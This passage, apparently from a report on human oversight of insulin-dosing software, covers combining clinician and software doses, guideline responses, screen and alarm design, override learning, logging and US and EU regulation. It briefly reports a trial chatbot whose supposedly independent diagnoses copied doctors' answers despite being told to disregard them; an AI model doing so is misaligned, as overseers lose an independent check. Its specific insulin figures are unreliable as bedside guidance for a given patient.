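Senior physician: 0.95² ÷ (1.18² + 0.95²) = 0.90 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 0.4

The formula uses standard deviations and these are average absolute errors, but their ratio is the same either way if both sets of errors have distributions of the same shape.

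Suppose the software recommends 7 units and a physician who has not yet seen that figure would give 4. With a junior physician, the combined dose is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8 units, and with a senior one it is 5.2. On these assumptions, a junior physician and the software together would have an average error of about 0.92 units, slightly less than a senior physician alone. This supports the check, since even the less accurate estimate makes the combined dose more accurate.

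The assumptions hold only in part, however, and independence is the most doubtful. Wang and colleagues trained RL-DITR partly to imitate clinicians, so it probably shares some of their mistakes. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of *r*, the weight becomes

*w* = (*c*² − *rsc*) ÷ (*s*² + *c*² − 2*rsc*)

If the software's and the physician's errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the software's weight rises to about 0.7 beside a junior physician and falls to 0.3 beside a senior one, so the more accurate of the two gets even more weight. The benefit of combining their estimates also nearly disappears, because the joint error with a junior physician is now 1.11 units, compared with 1.18 for the software alone.

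Clinicians' errors also don't average out to zero. At Vanderbilt, most overrides lowered the dose. If a junior physician's estimates are 2 units too low on average, a dose that gives those estimates a weight of 0.4 will be 0.8 units too low on average, no matter how many patients are included. The panel's doses were the standard, so senior physicians may have scored well partly because they shared the panel's habits.

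The weights also don't carry over to other wards. The training records came from patients in endocrinology departments who ate standard hospital meals and had no acute illness or surgery. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone treated with steroids. Nobody knows RL-DITR's error in a surgical patient on steroids. If it were twice as large and a junior physician did no worse than before, the software's weight when paired with that physician would fall from 0.6 to less than 0.3. However, the physician would probably do worse too.

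Averaging the program's dose with the physician's is most dangerous when only one of the doses accounts for a decisive fact. When lunch is cancelled and only the physician knows, the program recommends 7 units and the physician 2. A weighted average gives 5 units, and the 3 extra units are enough to lower glucose by 168 mg/dL. The formula also treats 3 units too many as no worse than 3 too few, although too much insulin is more dangerous.

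The size of the gap between the program's dose and the clinician's helps distinguish a wrong fact from ordinary disagreement. If the errors followed a bell curve, RL-DITR's dose and a junior physician's would differ by more than about 4.6 units only one time in 20. A gap of 9 units, like the one caused by entering pounds as kilograms, would arise about once in 8,000 doses. A wrong fact is a far more likely explanation, and the right response is to find it before giving any insulin. A gap of a unit or two is ordinary disagreement. In that case, a non-specialist can reasonably follow the program, while a senior endocrinologist has some grounds for preferring their own dose.

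### What the guidelines advise

Nurses can't estimate expected harms before every injection, so guidelines provide many of those judgments in advance. The table draws on the American and Austrian guidelines, the panel statement by Olsen and colleagues, the instructions built into the 2015 São Paulo calculator, and *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a 2025 position statement from the Brazilian Diabetes Society. The last column applies each view's general argument to the situation, and individual supporters might reach a different conclusion.

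| Situation | Response | What to do | Where the three views differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting | Reduce | Omit mealtime insulin. Keep basal and correction insulin. | Default: enter the fast and follow the new dose. Check: the nurse confirms that dose at the bedside. Automatic: leave the pump running, with adjusted settings. |
| Steroids started | Recheck the inputs, then follow | Enter the steroid. If the program has no field for it, ask for a new insulin order. | Default and automatic: let the program respond to rising readings. Check: raise the dose in advance. |
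| Steroids stopped or reduced | Reduce | Lower the insulin before the next dose and measure more often. | Default: follow only if the program has the new steroid dose. Check: a clinician makes the cut. Automatic: a closed loop can respond within minutes, but a weekly program can't. |
| Failing kidneys | Follow if the program has current results, otherwise reduce | Start at 0.2–0.3 units per kilogram a day. | Check: a clinician may reduce further than the program did. Default: change the program's rule instead. |
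| Tube feeding interrupted | Reduce at once | Start intravenous glucose, then recheck and recalculate. | Little difference. A closed loop cuts the insulin, but staff still have to give glucose. |
| Recent hypoglycemia | Recheck, then reduce | Treat the low first, measure again after 15 minutes and review the whole plan. | Default: follow if the program has the low reading and has lowered the dose. Check: a clinician reviews the plan anyway. Automatic: raise the glucose target. |
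| Ketoacidosis | Call a specialist | Use a ketoacidosis protocol, not a program for ordinary ward injections. | None. Olsen and colleagues advise against automatic delivery here. |

Guidelines differ on some details. For an operation, the American Diabetes Association suggests giving 75–80% of the usual long-acting insulin, which would be 12 to 13 of this patient's 16 basal units. Mader and colleagues generally keep the scheduled dose for routine operations. A program built on one guideline will look slightly wrong to a doctor trained on the other, but that alone is a poor reason to override it. Under all the guidelines, patients with type 1 diabetes must keep receiving background insulin even when they eat nothing, so a recommendation of no insulin for such a patient needs an immediate call.

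Steroids change when patients need insulin as well as how much. After a morning dose of prednisone, a common steroid, glucose typically starts near normal, climbs through the afternoon and peaks in the evening. If a program responds to high evening readings by raising every part of the daily dose, it will also raise insulin overnight, when the patient needs it least. The American Diabetes Association's standard approach is to give NPH, an insulin that peaks after about four to six hours, together with the steroid. The Brazilian statement suggests starting at 0.1 units per kilogram, or 8 units for the example patient.

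When a steroid is stopped, software that calculates doses from past readings can recommend too much insulin. GlucoTab, for example, recalculates the daily dose from the last 24 hours of readings, which still reflect the steroid. The doctor knows that the steroid has stopped, an important fact missing from those readings. This is much like Meehl's example, although the size of the effect is less certain. If the steroid had raised mealtime and correction doses by 40–60%, returning them to the old level means cutting them by about 29–38%.

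For weak kidneys, the Austrian range is 16 to 24 units a day for this patient. One downward step in the São Paulo calculator gives 0.35 units per kilogram, or 28 units. A doctor could therefore have a sound reason to reduce the dose further, even though the program has already adjusted for the kidneys. Unlike the nurse who counted the kidneys twice, the doctor is comparing the program's reduction with a published standard. The hospital should still decide the size of the reduction once and build it into the program, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

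An interrupted tube feed is the clearest emergency in the table. The American Diabetes Association advises about 1 unit of insulin for every 10–15 grams of carbohydrate in the feed, so a feed with 150 grams a day needs 10 to 15 units. Any of that insulin already under the skin keeps working after the feed stops. Lowering the next dose can't counteract it, so both the American and the Brazilian guidance recommend intravenous glucose.

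A clinician may also have reason to question the program's target when a patient is tube-fed. The American Diabetes Association warns that pushing glucose below 140 mg/dL during continuous feeding substantially increases the risk of hypoglycemia. The 2015 version of the São Paulo calculator raises the dose whenever average glucose exceeds 140 mg/dL. It would therefore raise the dose for a tube-fed patient averaging 150 mg/dL, which would be a bad idea even though the arithmetic is correct.

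The American Diabetes Association recommends reviewing the treatment plan after any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL. In one study it cites, 84% of hospital patients who had severe hypoglycemia had already had a milder low during the same stay. A mild low is therefore a strong reason to recheck the next dose, although this figure doesn't mean that most mild lows lead to severe ones. The São Paulo calculator recommends consulting a diabetes team if glucose swings between low and high within a short time.

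Ketoacidosis is easy to miss if staff rely on glucose alone. The São Paulo calculator displays a warning to rule it out when a reading is above 250 mg/dL, so the example patient, at exactly 250, would not trigger it. Some patients develop ketoacidosis with glucose below 200. Treatment also requires more than insulin. Umpierrez and colleagues summarize a talk that reported low potassium in 16–62% of patients treated for ketoacidosis or a related emergency, and that listed stopping the insulin infusion before the acid had cleared among the common mistakes. A nurse who sees falling glucose and a recommendation to stop insulin needs someone who can also interpret the blood acids.

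Advice to call a specialist helps only where one is available, though the specialist may not have to be in the building. The American Diabetes Association cites a study in which specialists reviewed patients' electronic records remotely and sent recommendations. Rates of both high and low glucose were 30–40% lower than under usual care, but the study was not a randomized trial, so other differences may explain part of the gap. If a surgical ward has no specialist available at night, even remotely, and the nurse's judgment conflicts with the program's dose for no clear reason, staff should measure glucose again within the hour, whichever dose the patient gets.

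## Which designs keep the clinician's check effective

Supporters of the three views also disagree about how much improving the design can help. People who want a check on every dose think better screens or alarms would let nurses catch more errors. People who favor following the software by default worry that these features will also make nurses reject more good doses. Supporters of automatic dosing would rather put the effort into sensors, dose caps and alarms that work even when nobody is checking the doses.

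No published trial seems to have measured how any of these designs changes the share of bad insulin doses that clinicians catch, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Automatic transfer of glucose values

If the meter sends its reading straight to the dosing program, nurses can't miscopy it.

A partial connection between the meter and the electronic record is not enough. In the trauma unit that Sowan and colleagues audited in 2016, a technician tested the patient's blood and wrote the result in a paper log, and a nurse then typed it into the record. The meter could upload its own readings, but only after someone docked it, which happened on average 8 hours after the test. Some readings took 56 hours. Nurses therefore had to dose from copied values before the accurate ones arrived. The upload also went to a different page of the record from the one where nurses entered readings, and 41%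 of readings never reached the nurses' page.

The main drawback is that hospitals must connect their glucose meters to the electronic record. Sowan and colleagues cite a survey of 825 American hospitals in which none had done this. That survey is at least seven years old, and many hospitals have probably connected their meters since.

Automatic transfer can't correct a reading that was already wrong on the meter, for example because the patient had juice on their fingers. It may also remove a safeguard, because a nurse who has to type 250 for a patient who was at 130 an hour ago might question the reading. The program should therefore flag readings that don't fit the earlier ones.

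### The inputs and trend behind a dose

A screen can display a recommendation of "7 units" alongside the patient's weight, the latest glucose readings and their times, the meal status and the insulin still acting. This is meant to prevent commission errors that start with a wrong input, such as the 176 kg weight that led to the 16-unit injection.

Nurses' reasons for rejecting advice suggest that they want this information. *Use of Simulation to Study Nurses Acceptance and Non-Acceptance* (Sousa, Dunn Lopez and colleagues, 2015) summarizes a twelve-month study of eProtocol-insulin in one intensive care unit. Nurses declined 2,077 of the program's 39,640 recommendations, or 5.2%. The most common reason, at 49.2%, was that they doubted the program had accounted for what was unusual about the patient.

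When the screen shows the inputs behind a dose, a nurse who doubts the dose can check them. If the screen shows a tube feed running but the feed is off, the nurse should correct the entry and have the program recalculate the dose. If the screen already shows the feed as off, the program has accounted for the change, and lowering the dose further would count it twice.

A crowded screen makes the clinician's check harder. Experiments with wrong prescribing alerts found that people sometimes look at the right information without taking it in. It would probably be better to display only the inputs that a nurse can verify at the bedside and that may have changed since the last dose. These would include whether the patient's lunch has arrived, but not the patient's age.

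### Scope warnings and dose limits

A program can warn the nurse, or refuse to calculate a dose, when a patient falls outside its scope. The simplest version checks the record for facts such as pregnancy, type 1 diabetes or a steroid order. For a system trained on patient records, developers could also measure how much the new patient's data differ from those records. Both versions help keep the nurse from accepting a dose meant for a different kind of patient, but neither helps if the fact that puts the patient out of scope isn't in the record.

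Too many warnings will wear out the staff. In *Facilitators and Barriers to Interacting With Clinical Decision Support in the ICU*, Wong, Berenbrok and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have linked alert fatigue to patient harm, and that intensive-care clinicians may be especially prone to it. The number of warnings depends largely on when they appear. Suppose 6 patients on a ward take steroids, and each gets four insulin injections a day and stays five days. A warning at every injection would appear 24 times a day, but one that appeared only when a doctor started or stopped the steroid would appear two or three times a day.

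How a nurse clears a warning also matters. Sousa and colleagues asked 21 nurses to update care plans for two imaginary patients near the end of life, using software with a blinking red button that disappeared only when they had accepted every suggestion. The nurses accepted 73% of the suggestions, and their questionnaire answers suggest that some did so just because the button was there. This was a small pilot of software that one of the researchers now sells, but the lesson is plausible. A scope warning on an insulin program should clear once the nurse has checked the patient, whether or not the nurse gives the advised dose.

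Dose limits catch very large errors even if the nurse notices nothing. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the dose with. Suppose a hospital limits mealtime injections to 0.15 units per kilogram. For the 80 kg patient the limit should be 12 units, which would stop the 16-unit injection caused by entering pounds as kilograms. But the program would calculate the limit from the same wrong weight:

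176 × 0.15 = 26.4 units

The 16 units would pass. A limit on change instead compares each dose with the previous day's. If lunch insulin can't rise by more than 50% in a day, a patient who got 7 units one day can get at most 10.5 the next. That would stop the 16 units, but the limit can't work on the day of admission, when there is no earlier dose. It would also stop some correct doses, because a patient who starts a high dose of steroids may need 60% more insulin, or 11.2 units.

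When a dose exceeds the limit, an advisory system should prompt the clinician for a new weight or glucose reading. If it instead cut a 16-unit dose to the 10.5 units that the limit on change allows, a patient who needed 7 units would still get 3.5 too many. The system should not limit how quickly insulin can be reduced, since a patient whose tube feed stops may need to go from 6 units an hour to none. Clinicians already override most maximum-dose alerts for good reason, so they would soon ignore alerts from a single hospital-wide limit.

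### The clinician's own estimate before the advice

Clinicians who write down a dose before seeing the program's can compare the two instead of starting from the program's figure. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. It also keeps the two estimates more independent, and a second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first.

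Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after making their own diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors, nearly all internists, to two groups that used a customized version of GPT-4. The 27 doctors in one group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the other worked out an answer first, pasted it into the program with the case, and then decided whether to revise it. The program also compared the two analyses, listing where they agreed and disagreed and criticizing each diagnosis. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

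| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Doctors who answered before seeing the AI took about a minute longer per case, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

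The trial can't settle whether dosing software should ask for the clinician's estimate first, although its result looks like evidence against doing so. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, so doctors generally gained by moving toward its answer. A safety check has to work when the advice is wrong. Some doctors did do worse after seeing the AI's analysis. Among those who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

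An earlier experiment with medical AI did compare responses to right and wrong advice. People who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often in both cases. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Writing an answer first seems to have made people more willing to reject advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

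The value of requiring nurses to estimate the dose depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose 1 dose in 1,000 is bad, and the requirement makes nurses reject an extra 1% of all doses, whether good or bad. In 100,000 doses, they would reject 1 more bad dose and 999 more good ones. If 1 dose in 10 were bad, they would reject 100 more bad doses and 900 more good ones.

The estimate would also take time, and nurses working by hand would sometimes get it wrong. Estimating makes more sense for the first dose after admission, or when a doctor uses a learned system for a complicated patient, than for every hourly adjustment. Instead of estimating the dose, a nurse could answer "Will this patient eat lunch?" before seeing the 7 units, which takes a few seconds and supplies a fact that the program may lack.

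The trial also found that when doctors answered first, their answers influenced the chatbot, even though it had been told to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% when the chatbot had gone first. A fixed-rule dosing program doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the nurse's estimate. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a chatbot should keep the clinician's dose out of the conversation until the chatbot has given its own.

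### Explanations and stated uncertainty

In the experiments on sepsis treatment and on imaginary insulin doses, explanations made people more confident in the advice or more likely to follow it, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations are meant to help the clinician spot faulty reasoning, but one such as "dose raised because glucose is rising" can sound convincing even when the glucose reading is wrong.

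Stated uncertainty is more promising because it can tell a nurse when to measure again. STAR already calculates a range of possible glucose outcomes for each option. RL-DITR's predictions could carry a range too. They missed the actual glucose by an average of 38 mg/dL in one test set, which for a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48. A predicted glucose of 140 after lunch would then have this 95% range:

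140 ± 1.96 × 48 ≈ 46 to 234 mg/dL

The chance of falling below 70 would be about 7%. That is probably too high, since patients in the program's first bedside trial spent only 1.3% of the time below 70. A nurse can use a stated risk only if it is calibrated, meaning that lows follow about 7 of every 100 doses with a stated risk of 7%. Nurses would also learn to ignore the range if the program showed one this wide for nearly every dose. The program would help more if it showed the range only when it was unusually wide for that patient, along with an earlier time for the next reading.

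### Required reasons for an override

Many programs prompt clinicians to give a reason when they change a dose. The prompt targets under-reliance, because it can make a nurse reconsider an override that rests only on habit. Developers also learn from the reasons which facts the program lacks.

Giving a reason for each override takes little time. In the eProtocol-insulin study, nurses across the whole unit declined about six recommendations a day. At ten seconds each, giving reasons took them about a minute a day. The more serious problem is that overriding becomes more work than accepting, which encourages a hurried nurse to press "confirm". A hospital could offset this by also asking for a reason after a random sample of accepted doses. Asking after all of the unit's roughly 109 daily recommendations would take about 18 minutes a day.

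The reasons clinicians give may not be very informative. In the same study, 27.3% of the reasons were "other factors", and another reason, doubt that the program had captured the patient's circumstances, doesn't show which circumstance was missing. Options such as "patient not eating" or "feed stopped" would be more useful, and a single tap on one could also update the program's input and produce a new dose.

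### Training software on overrides

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using overrides as training data. They work for Altitude, a company whose software supports the care of chronic illness. They argue that a clinician who replaces a recommended action with another expresses a preference that can train the system, much as people's ratings of answers are used to train chatbots. They first sort overrides into five types, because most of them should not lead to a different recommendation. The examples below apply these types to insulin.

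| Type of override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient left lunch uneaten. | Add the missing fact to the program's inputs. |
| Judgment | An endocrinologist has the same facts but prefers a lower dose. | Change how the program scores doses. |
| Workflow | The nurse agrees with the dose but the patient is away at a scan. | Nothing. Leave the case out of the training data. |
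| Protocol | The program advises stopping insulin, but the hospital's ketoacidosis rule is to continue. | Add the hospital's rule. |
| Capability | A new nurse has never given 12 units and gives 8. | Support the nurse. Keep the recommendation. |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system would have to infer the type from patterns. If it didn't, it could develop what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors reject a correct recommendation because they have never started that drug. A simple learning system would classify the recommendation as bad and stop making it.

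Insulin has its own version of this danger. Most overrides at Vanderbilt lowered the dose, probably in large part because nurses feared hypoglycemia. A program trained on those choices could learn the same fear. Singh and colleagues model the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative dose *a* to the recommended dose *r* as

P = σ(β[R(*a*) − R(*r*)])

where R is the true value of a dose to the patient, β measures how reliable the clinician's choices are, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) turns the result into a probability.

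Suppose the program advises 7 units, and nurses give 5 instead in 80% of such cases. With β = 1, the data imply that 5 units is better by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4 points of value. The retrained program would advise 5 units, which by the earlier rule would leave the patient's glucose about 112 mg/dL higher than 7 units would.

Giving these nurses a lower β doesn't solve the problem by itself. With β = 0.5, the difference needed to explain the same 80% doubles to 2.8. In the formula, low skill makes choices more random, whereas fear pushes nearly every choice in the same direction. A lower β reduces these nurses' influence relative to other clinicians, but this helps only if the others don't share their fear.

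Singh and colleagues propose training a second model to estimate each clinician's skill in each area, and also using patients' later results. They have not yet reported whether this works. Later results would need careful interpretation, because clinicians override more often in patients whose glucose is hard to control. For now, a hospital could safely use overrides to find missing inputs, such as a field for uneaten meals. It should lower the software's doses only after specialists have reviewed a sample of cases without knowing what the nurses did.

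### Training the staff

The evidence for training, which is meant to help with every kind of error, is mixed. A chatbot's errors still lowered the scores of physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course. Berkhout and colleagues (2025), who examined nurses' use of decision software, list training among the factors that can help or hinder, depending on the circumstances.

Practice at catching specific errors seems more promising than general warnings about AI. Nurses could work through simulated cases in which the weight is in pounds, the feed has stopped or the steroid has ended, mixed with many more in which the advice is right. Nurses who see only errors may learn to reject everything. A one-hour session for the 57 nurses in the trauma unit that Sowan and colleagues audited would take 57 hours of nursing time, and the hospital would have to repeat the session as staff changed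 and nurses forgot what they had learned.

### A second, independent alarm

An alarm that doesn't depend on a dose recommendation can protect against omission errors. For example, a separate program could check for signs of trouble between glucose readings, such as after a tube feed stops overnight.

Momenzadeh and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles have built a model that predicts hypoglycemia in hospital inpatients over the next 24 hours, according to HealthDay's *Model IDs Inpatients at Risk for Hypoglycemia Within 24 Hours* (2026). They used records from 143,124 hospital admissions. The model uses data from the previous five days in four-hour blocks, including drugs, laboratory results, diet orders and the percentage of each meal the patient ate. Recent insulin and earlier hypoglycemia were among the informative predictors.

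At the researchers' chosen threshold, the model had a recall of 0.44, which is the share of hypoglycemia cases it flagged, and a precision of 0.23, which is the share of its flags that were correct. For every 100 cases of hypoglycemia, that means

- 44 correct alarms and 56 missed cases
- 44 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 191 alarms in total, about 147 of them false

If a nurse spent five minutes on each alarm, nurses would spend about 22 minutes for each correct one. That would be worthwhile if the nurse could then prevent the low. But three alarms in four would be false, and more than half of the lows would occur without an alarm, so nurses who had come to rely on it would get no warning of them.

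The model's performance stayed stable when the researchers tested it daily on live records, so it can predict hypoglycemia under realistic conditions. That doesn't mean patients benefit, because a nurse may already be watching the patients it flags, or may not know how to respond to a risk spread over 24 hours. Measuring any benefit would require a trial in which some wards receive the alarms and others don't. The trial should preferably be independent, because Cedars-Sinai has filed patent applications on the model.

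*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Near-Term Risk* (2021), based on 54,978 admissions, suggested that an alert built on its model could reduce hypoglycemia. *Challenges with Implementing Predictive Models for Inpatient Hypoglycemic Events* (2025) describes a Wake Forest team's model that estimated the risk of hypoglycemia in the 24 hours after a patient's first reading between 70 and 90 mg/dL. Given one patient who went on to have hypoglycemia and one who didn't, the model would give the first a higher risk 69% of the time. The team decided not to use it, partly because the electronic record didn't contain some important predictors in a usable form.

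This kind of alarm is also only partly independent of the dosing program. It can use information that many dosing programs lack, such as how much the patient ate, but a wrong glucose value in the record could cause errors in both. A glucose sensor with its own low-glucose alarm protects better against this problem because it takes a new measurement.

### Good designs on a busy unit

An insulin program can give sound advice and still fail because it fits poorly into clinicians' work. Campion and colleagues watched 25 nurses use such a program in two intensive care units at Vanderbilt and interviewed seven, according to a summary by Sousa and colleagues. The nurses' trust in the program helped them use it, but they had to fit it around other work, it did not remind them of tasks, and parts of its screen could cause errors.

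Suppose a nurse is due to take a glucose reading at 3:00, but responds to another patient's ventilator alarm at 2:50 and returns at 3:40. If glucose is falling as fast as in the earlier example of a late reading, it has dropped another 36 mg/dL since 3:00. A reminder to a second nurse might have prevented the delay.

The Vanderbilt nurses also relied on a sheet of paper at the bedside, which Campion and colleagues consider helpful. Paper lets a nurse note a reading without walking to a computer, but someone then has to type it into the program. In the hospital's earlier study, 5.3% of the typed values did not match the meter. Removing the paper to prevent these errors might make it harder for nurses to keep up.

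*Design and implementation of GRIP* (2005) describes a glucose-control program used in a surgical intensive care unit. The unit's blood analyzer took about two minutes, and most nurses waited beside it for the result, so the designers put GRIP's computer next to the analyzer. This makes it easy to enter results promptly and read the advice, but a nurse standing there may not be able to see whether the patient's feed is running. The program would still need a final check at the bedside.

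Sometimes a protocol requires readings more often than staff can take them. After finding that 47% of readings were off schedule, Shulman and colleagues discussed the problem with their nurses and reduced the required frequency. Staff can keep to the reduced schedule, but it gives them less early warning. Pujia and colleagues recommend reminders and a clear rule about whom to call when a reading is late, although their survey did not test either.

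Nurses don't necessarily resent the software. *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses* reports a survey of Swedish nurses about a program that checks which intravenous drugs can share a line. Fewer than 60% endorsed any of the proposed barriers, such as lack of time and threats to their autonomy. But entering a glucose reading every hour is more work than looking up a drug combination.

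### Who is watching, and what they can do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for finding such gaps before a patient is harmed. The framework, which responds partly to laws that require human oversight, separates working with the AI from overseeing it and divides oversight into three layers. At the real-time layer, someone watches individual outputs and can stop them. At the systemic layer, people look for patterns over weeks and change the software, the training or the staffing. At the compliance layer, others enforce regulations and contracts.

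People in each layer monitor what happens, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible at that moment.

"A nurse oversees the system" is too vague to show whether these conditions are met when the feed stops at 2 a.m. The nurse may know what a stopped feed means but get no signal from the pump, or may hear an alarm but not be allowed to stop the insulin without calling a doctor. More training would solve neither problem. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

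In their insulin case, Gaube and colleagues describe a person with type 1 diabetes who uses a hybrid closed loop at home. The patient does most of the real-time oversight, sometimes with help from a parent or school nurse. The patient compares the screen with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, and can accept a suggested dose, give a different one, change the target temporarily, do a finger-prick test or switch the automation off. Gaube and colleagues say this oversight can fail when there are too many alarms, when nobody notices a blocked pump, or when the patient trusts the screen more than their own symptoms. Clinicians review the data about every three months for problems such as high glucose after most meals, while the manufacturer's engineers look for faults across many users.

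In a hospital, however, a sedated patient can't report sweating, and a nurse with several patients can't watch one screen continuously. Clinicians would also have to review the data much more often than every three months, because most patients are discharged sooner.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on paper for four kinds of work and found hidden gaps. In hiring, for example, two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen with GlucoTab, since a doctor confirms the daily total and a nurse confirms each injection. These exercises show that the framework can help people ask useful questions, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm.

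### What a hospital should log

To judge how well its clinicians catch bad doses, a hospital has to know which doses were bad. It can look for inputs that later turned out to be wrong, which is cheaper than having specialists review a large random sample of doses. For example, the glucose meter's upload may differ from the value a nurse typed, a ward scale may give a different weight from the one recorded in the emergency department, or the feeding pump's record may show that the feed had stopped before the dose.

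For this, the hospital has to keep records that a simple list of doses would leave out.

| What to log | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The time of each glucose reading, when it reached the program and when the nurse confirmed the dose | Late readings and delays in transfer |
| Every input the program used, with its source and any later correction | Which recommendations rested on wrong facts |
| The software version and any limit or warning that applied | Whether an update made errors more common |
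| The clinician's own estimate, if the program asked for one first | How far the advice shifted the dose |
| Each alarm, the response and the time it took | Whether staff have begun to ignore alarms |
| Periods when the software was unavailable or nobody used it | Omission errors and gaps in treatment |

Gaube and colleagues recommend that hospitals review such logs on a schedule and after incidents or software updates. They also warn that the logs may lack the context needed to understand a decision, so someone still has to talk to the staff.

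The hospital can then calculate how often nurses catch bad doses and how often they apparently override the software needlessly. Suppose it finds 60 doses based on a wrong weight, a mistyped reading or a stopped feed, and nurses had corrected 24 of them. They caught 40% of these bad doses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 53%. If they also changed 200 of 10,000 doses with no known fault, they apparently overrode 2% of those doses needlessly. The catch rate covers only errors that left a trace in the records, so the hospital should not assume that nurses catch other errors equally often.

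A hospital can tell whether a design change helped by comparing the rates of caught bad doses and needless overrides before and after it. Suppose that after the hospital adds the inputs to the screen, nurses catch 36 of 60 bad doses, or 60%. If needless overrides stay at 2%, the distance *d* from signal detection theory rises from about 1.8 to 2.3, which means the nurses are better at telling good doses from bad. If needless overrides rise to 5%, *d* is only 1.9, and the nurses catch 12 more bad doses but change 300 more good ones, mostly because they have become more suspicious.

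## What the law requires and who is liable

The law, like much of the design work, is based on the assumption that a clinician who can check a dose will do so. In the United States, that assumption helps determine which software the Food and Drug Administration regulates. European law turns it into a duty of human oversight, and courts rely on it when they decide who should pay for a patient's injury.

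### When US law treats dosing software as a device

Software that guides treatment is normally a medical device in the United States. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some programs that advise health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued on January 6. That one had replaced a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to see when the agency expects to regulate them.

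A program is unregulated only if it meets all four criteria in the Act. The table applies these criteria to a program that advises 7 units before lunch, following the guidance's interpretation as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| To be exempt, the software must | The program that advises 7 units |
|---|---|
| not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Passes with a single glucose result. Fails with readings from a continuous sensor. |
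| display or analyze medical information | Passes with weight, diagnosis and a laboratory glucose value. |
| support a professional's decision without giving a specific treatment instruction | Probably fails, because "7 units" is specific. A list of options could pass. |
| let the professional review the basis of the advice instead of relying mainly on the software | Could pass if the nurse can see the inputs and rules and has time to consider them. |

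Repeated finger-prick readings fall between a single result and a continuous stream of sensor data. Under the guidance, hourly pulse and oxygen measurements count as a pattern, but a program can use daily blood chemistry to suggest intravenous fluids and still be exempt. An infusion program that uses hourly glucose readings looks more like the hourly pulse and oxygen example, but a ward program that uses four readings a day is harder to classify.

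As an exception to the third criterion, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A company could argue that 7 units is the only appropriate dose, but that would be hard to defend because even senior physicians differed from RL-DITR's expert panel by almost a unit on average. National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

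The FDA considers automation bias under the fourth criterion. It says that the bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore cannot meet that criterion. The agency lists a calculator that helps patients choose a mealtime insulin dose as an example of a device, because its users are patients and the decision is urgent.

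According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that made software fail the third criterion because of urgency, and added urgency and the level of automation to the fourth. Both fit better there. Urgency affects whether a nurse can check a dose of "7 units", but it doesn't change how specific that dose is.

Most products that calculate a dose for a particular patient will therefore need clearance, as EndoTool, Glucommander and MODI did. A company might avoid needing clearance with a program that lists guideline-based starting regimens for a doctor to consider on the morning round. The FDA would still expect the company to describe the program's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and its validation results, and to flag missing values.

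The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A company doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review the basis of the advice, although the guidance says that some developers may need usability tests. Lyell's students could open a drug reference from a false alert but mostly acted on the alert anyway. 510(k) clearance doesn't necessarily show that nurses will catch a device's errors either, because they may miss the errors of both the new device and the older one it matches.

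Some AI falls outside these rules. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, notes that the FDA oversees only software that meets the definition of a device. A general chatbot may not meet that definition, even if a nurse uses it to ask for a dose. A separate federal rule, described by the American Medical Association (AMA), requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This rule could matter if a dosing program made larger errors in groups that were rare in its training records.

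The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection is weak for insulin-dosing software, because a wrong dose can injure a patient within hours.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

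The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is the case for most software that guides treatment.

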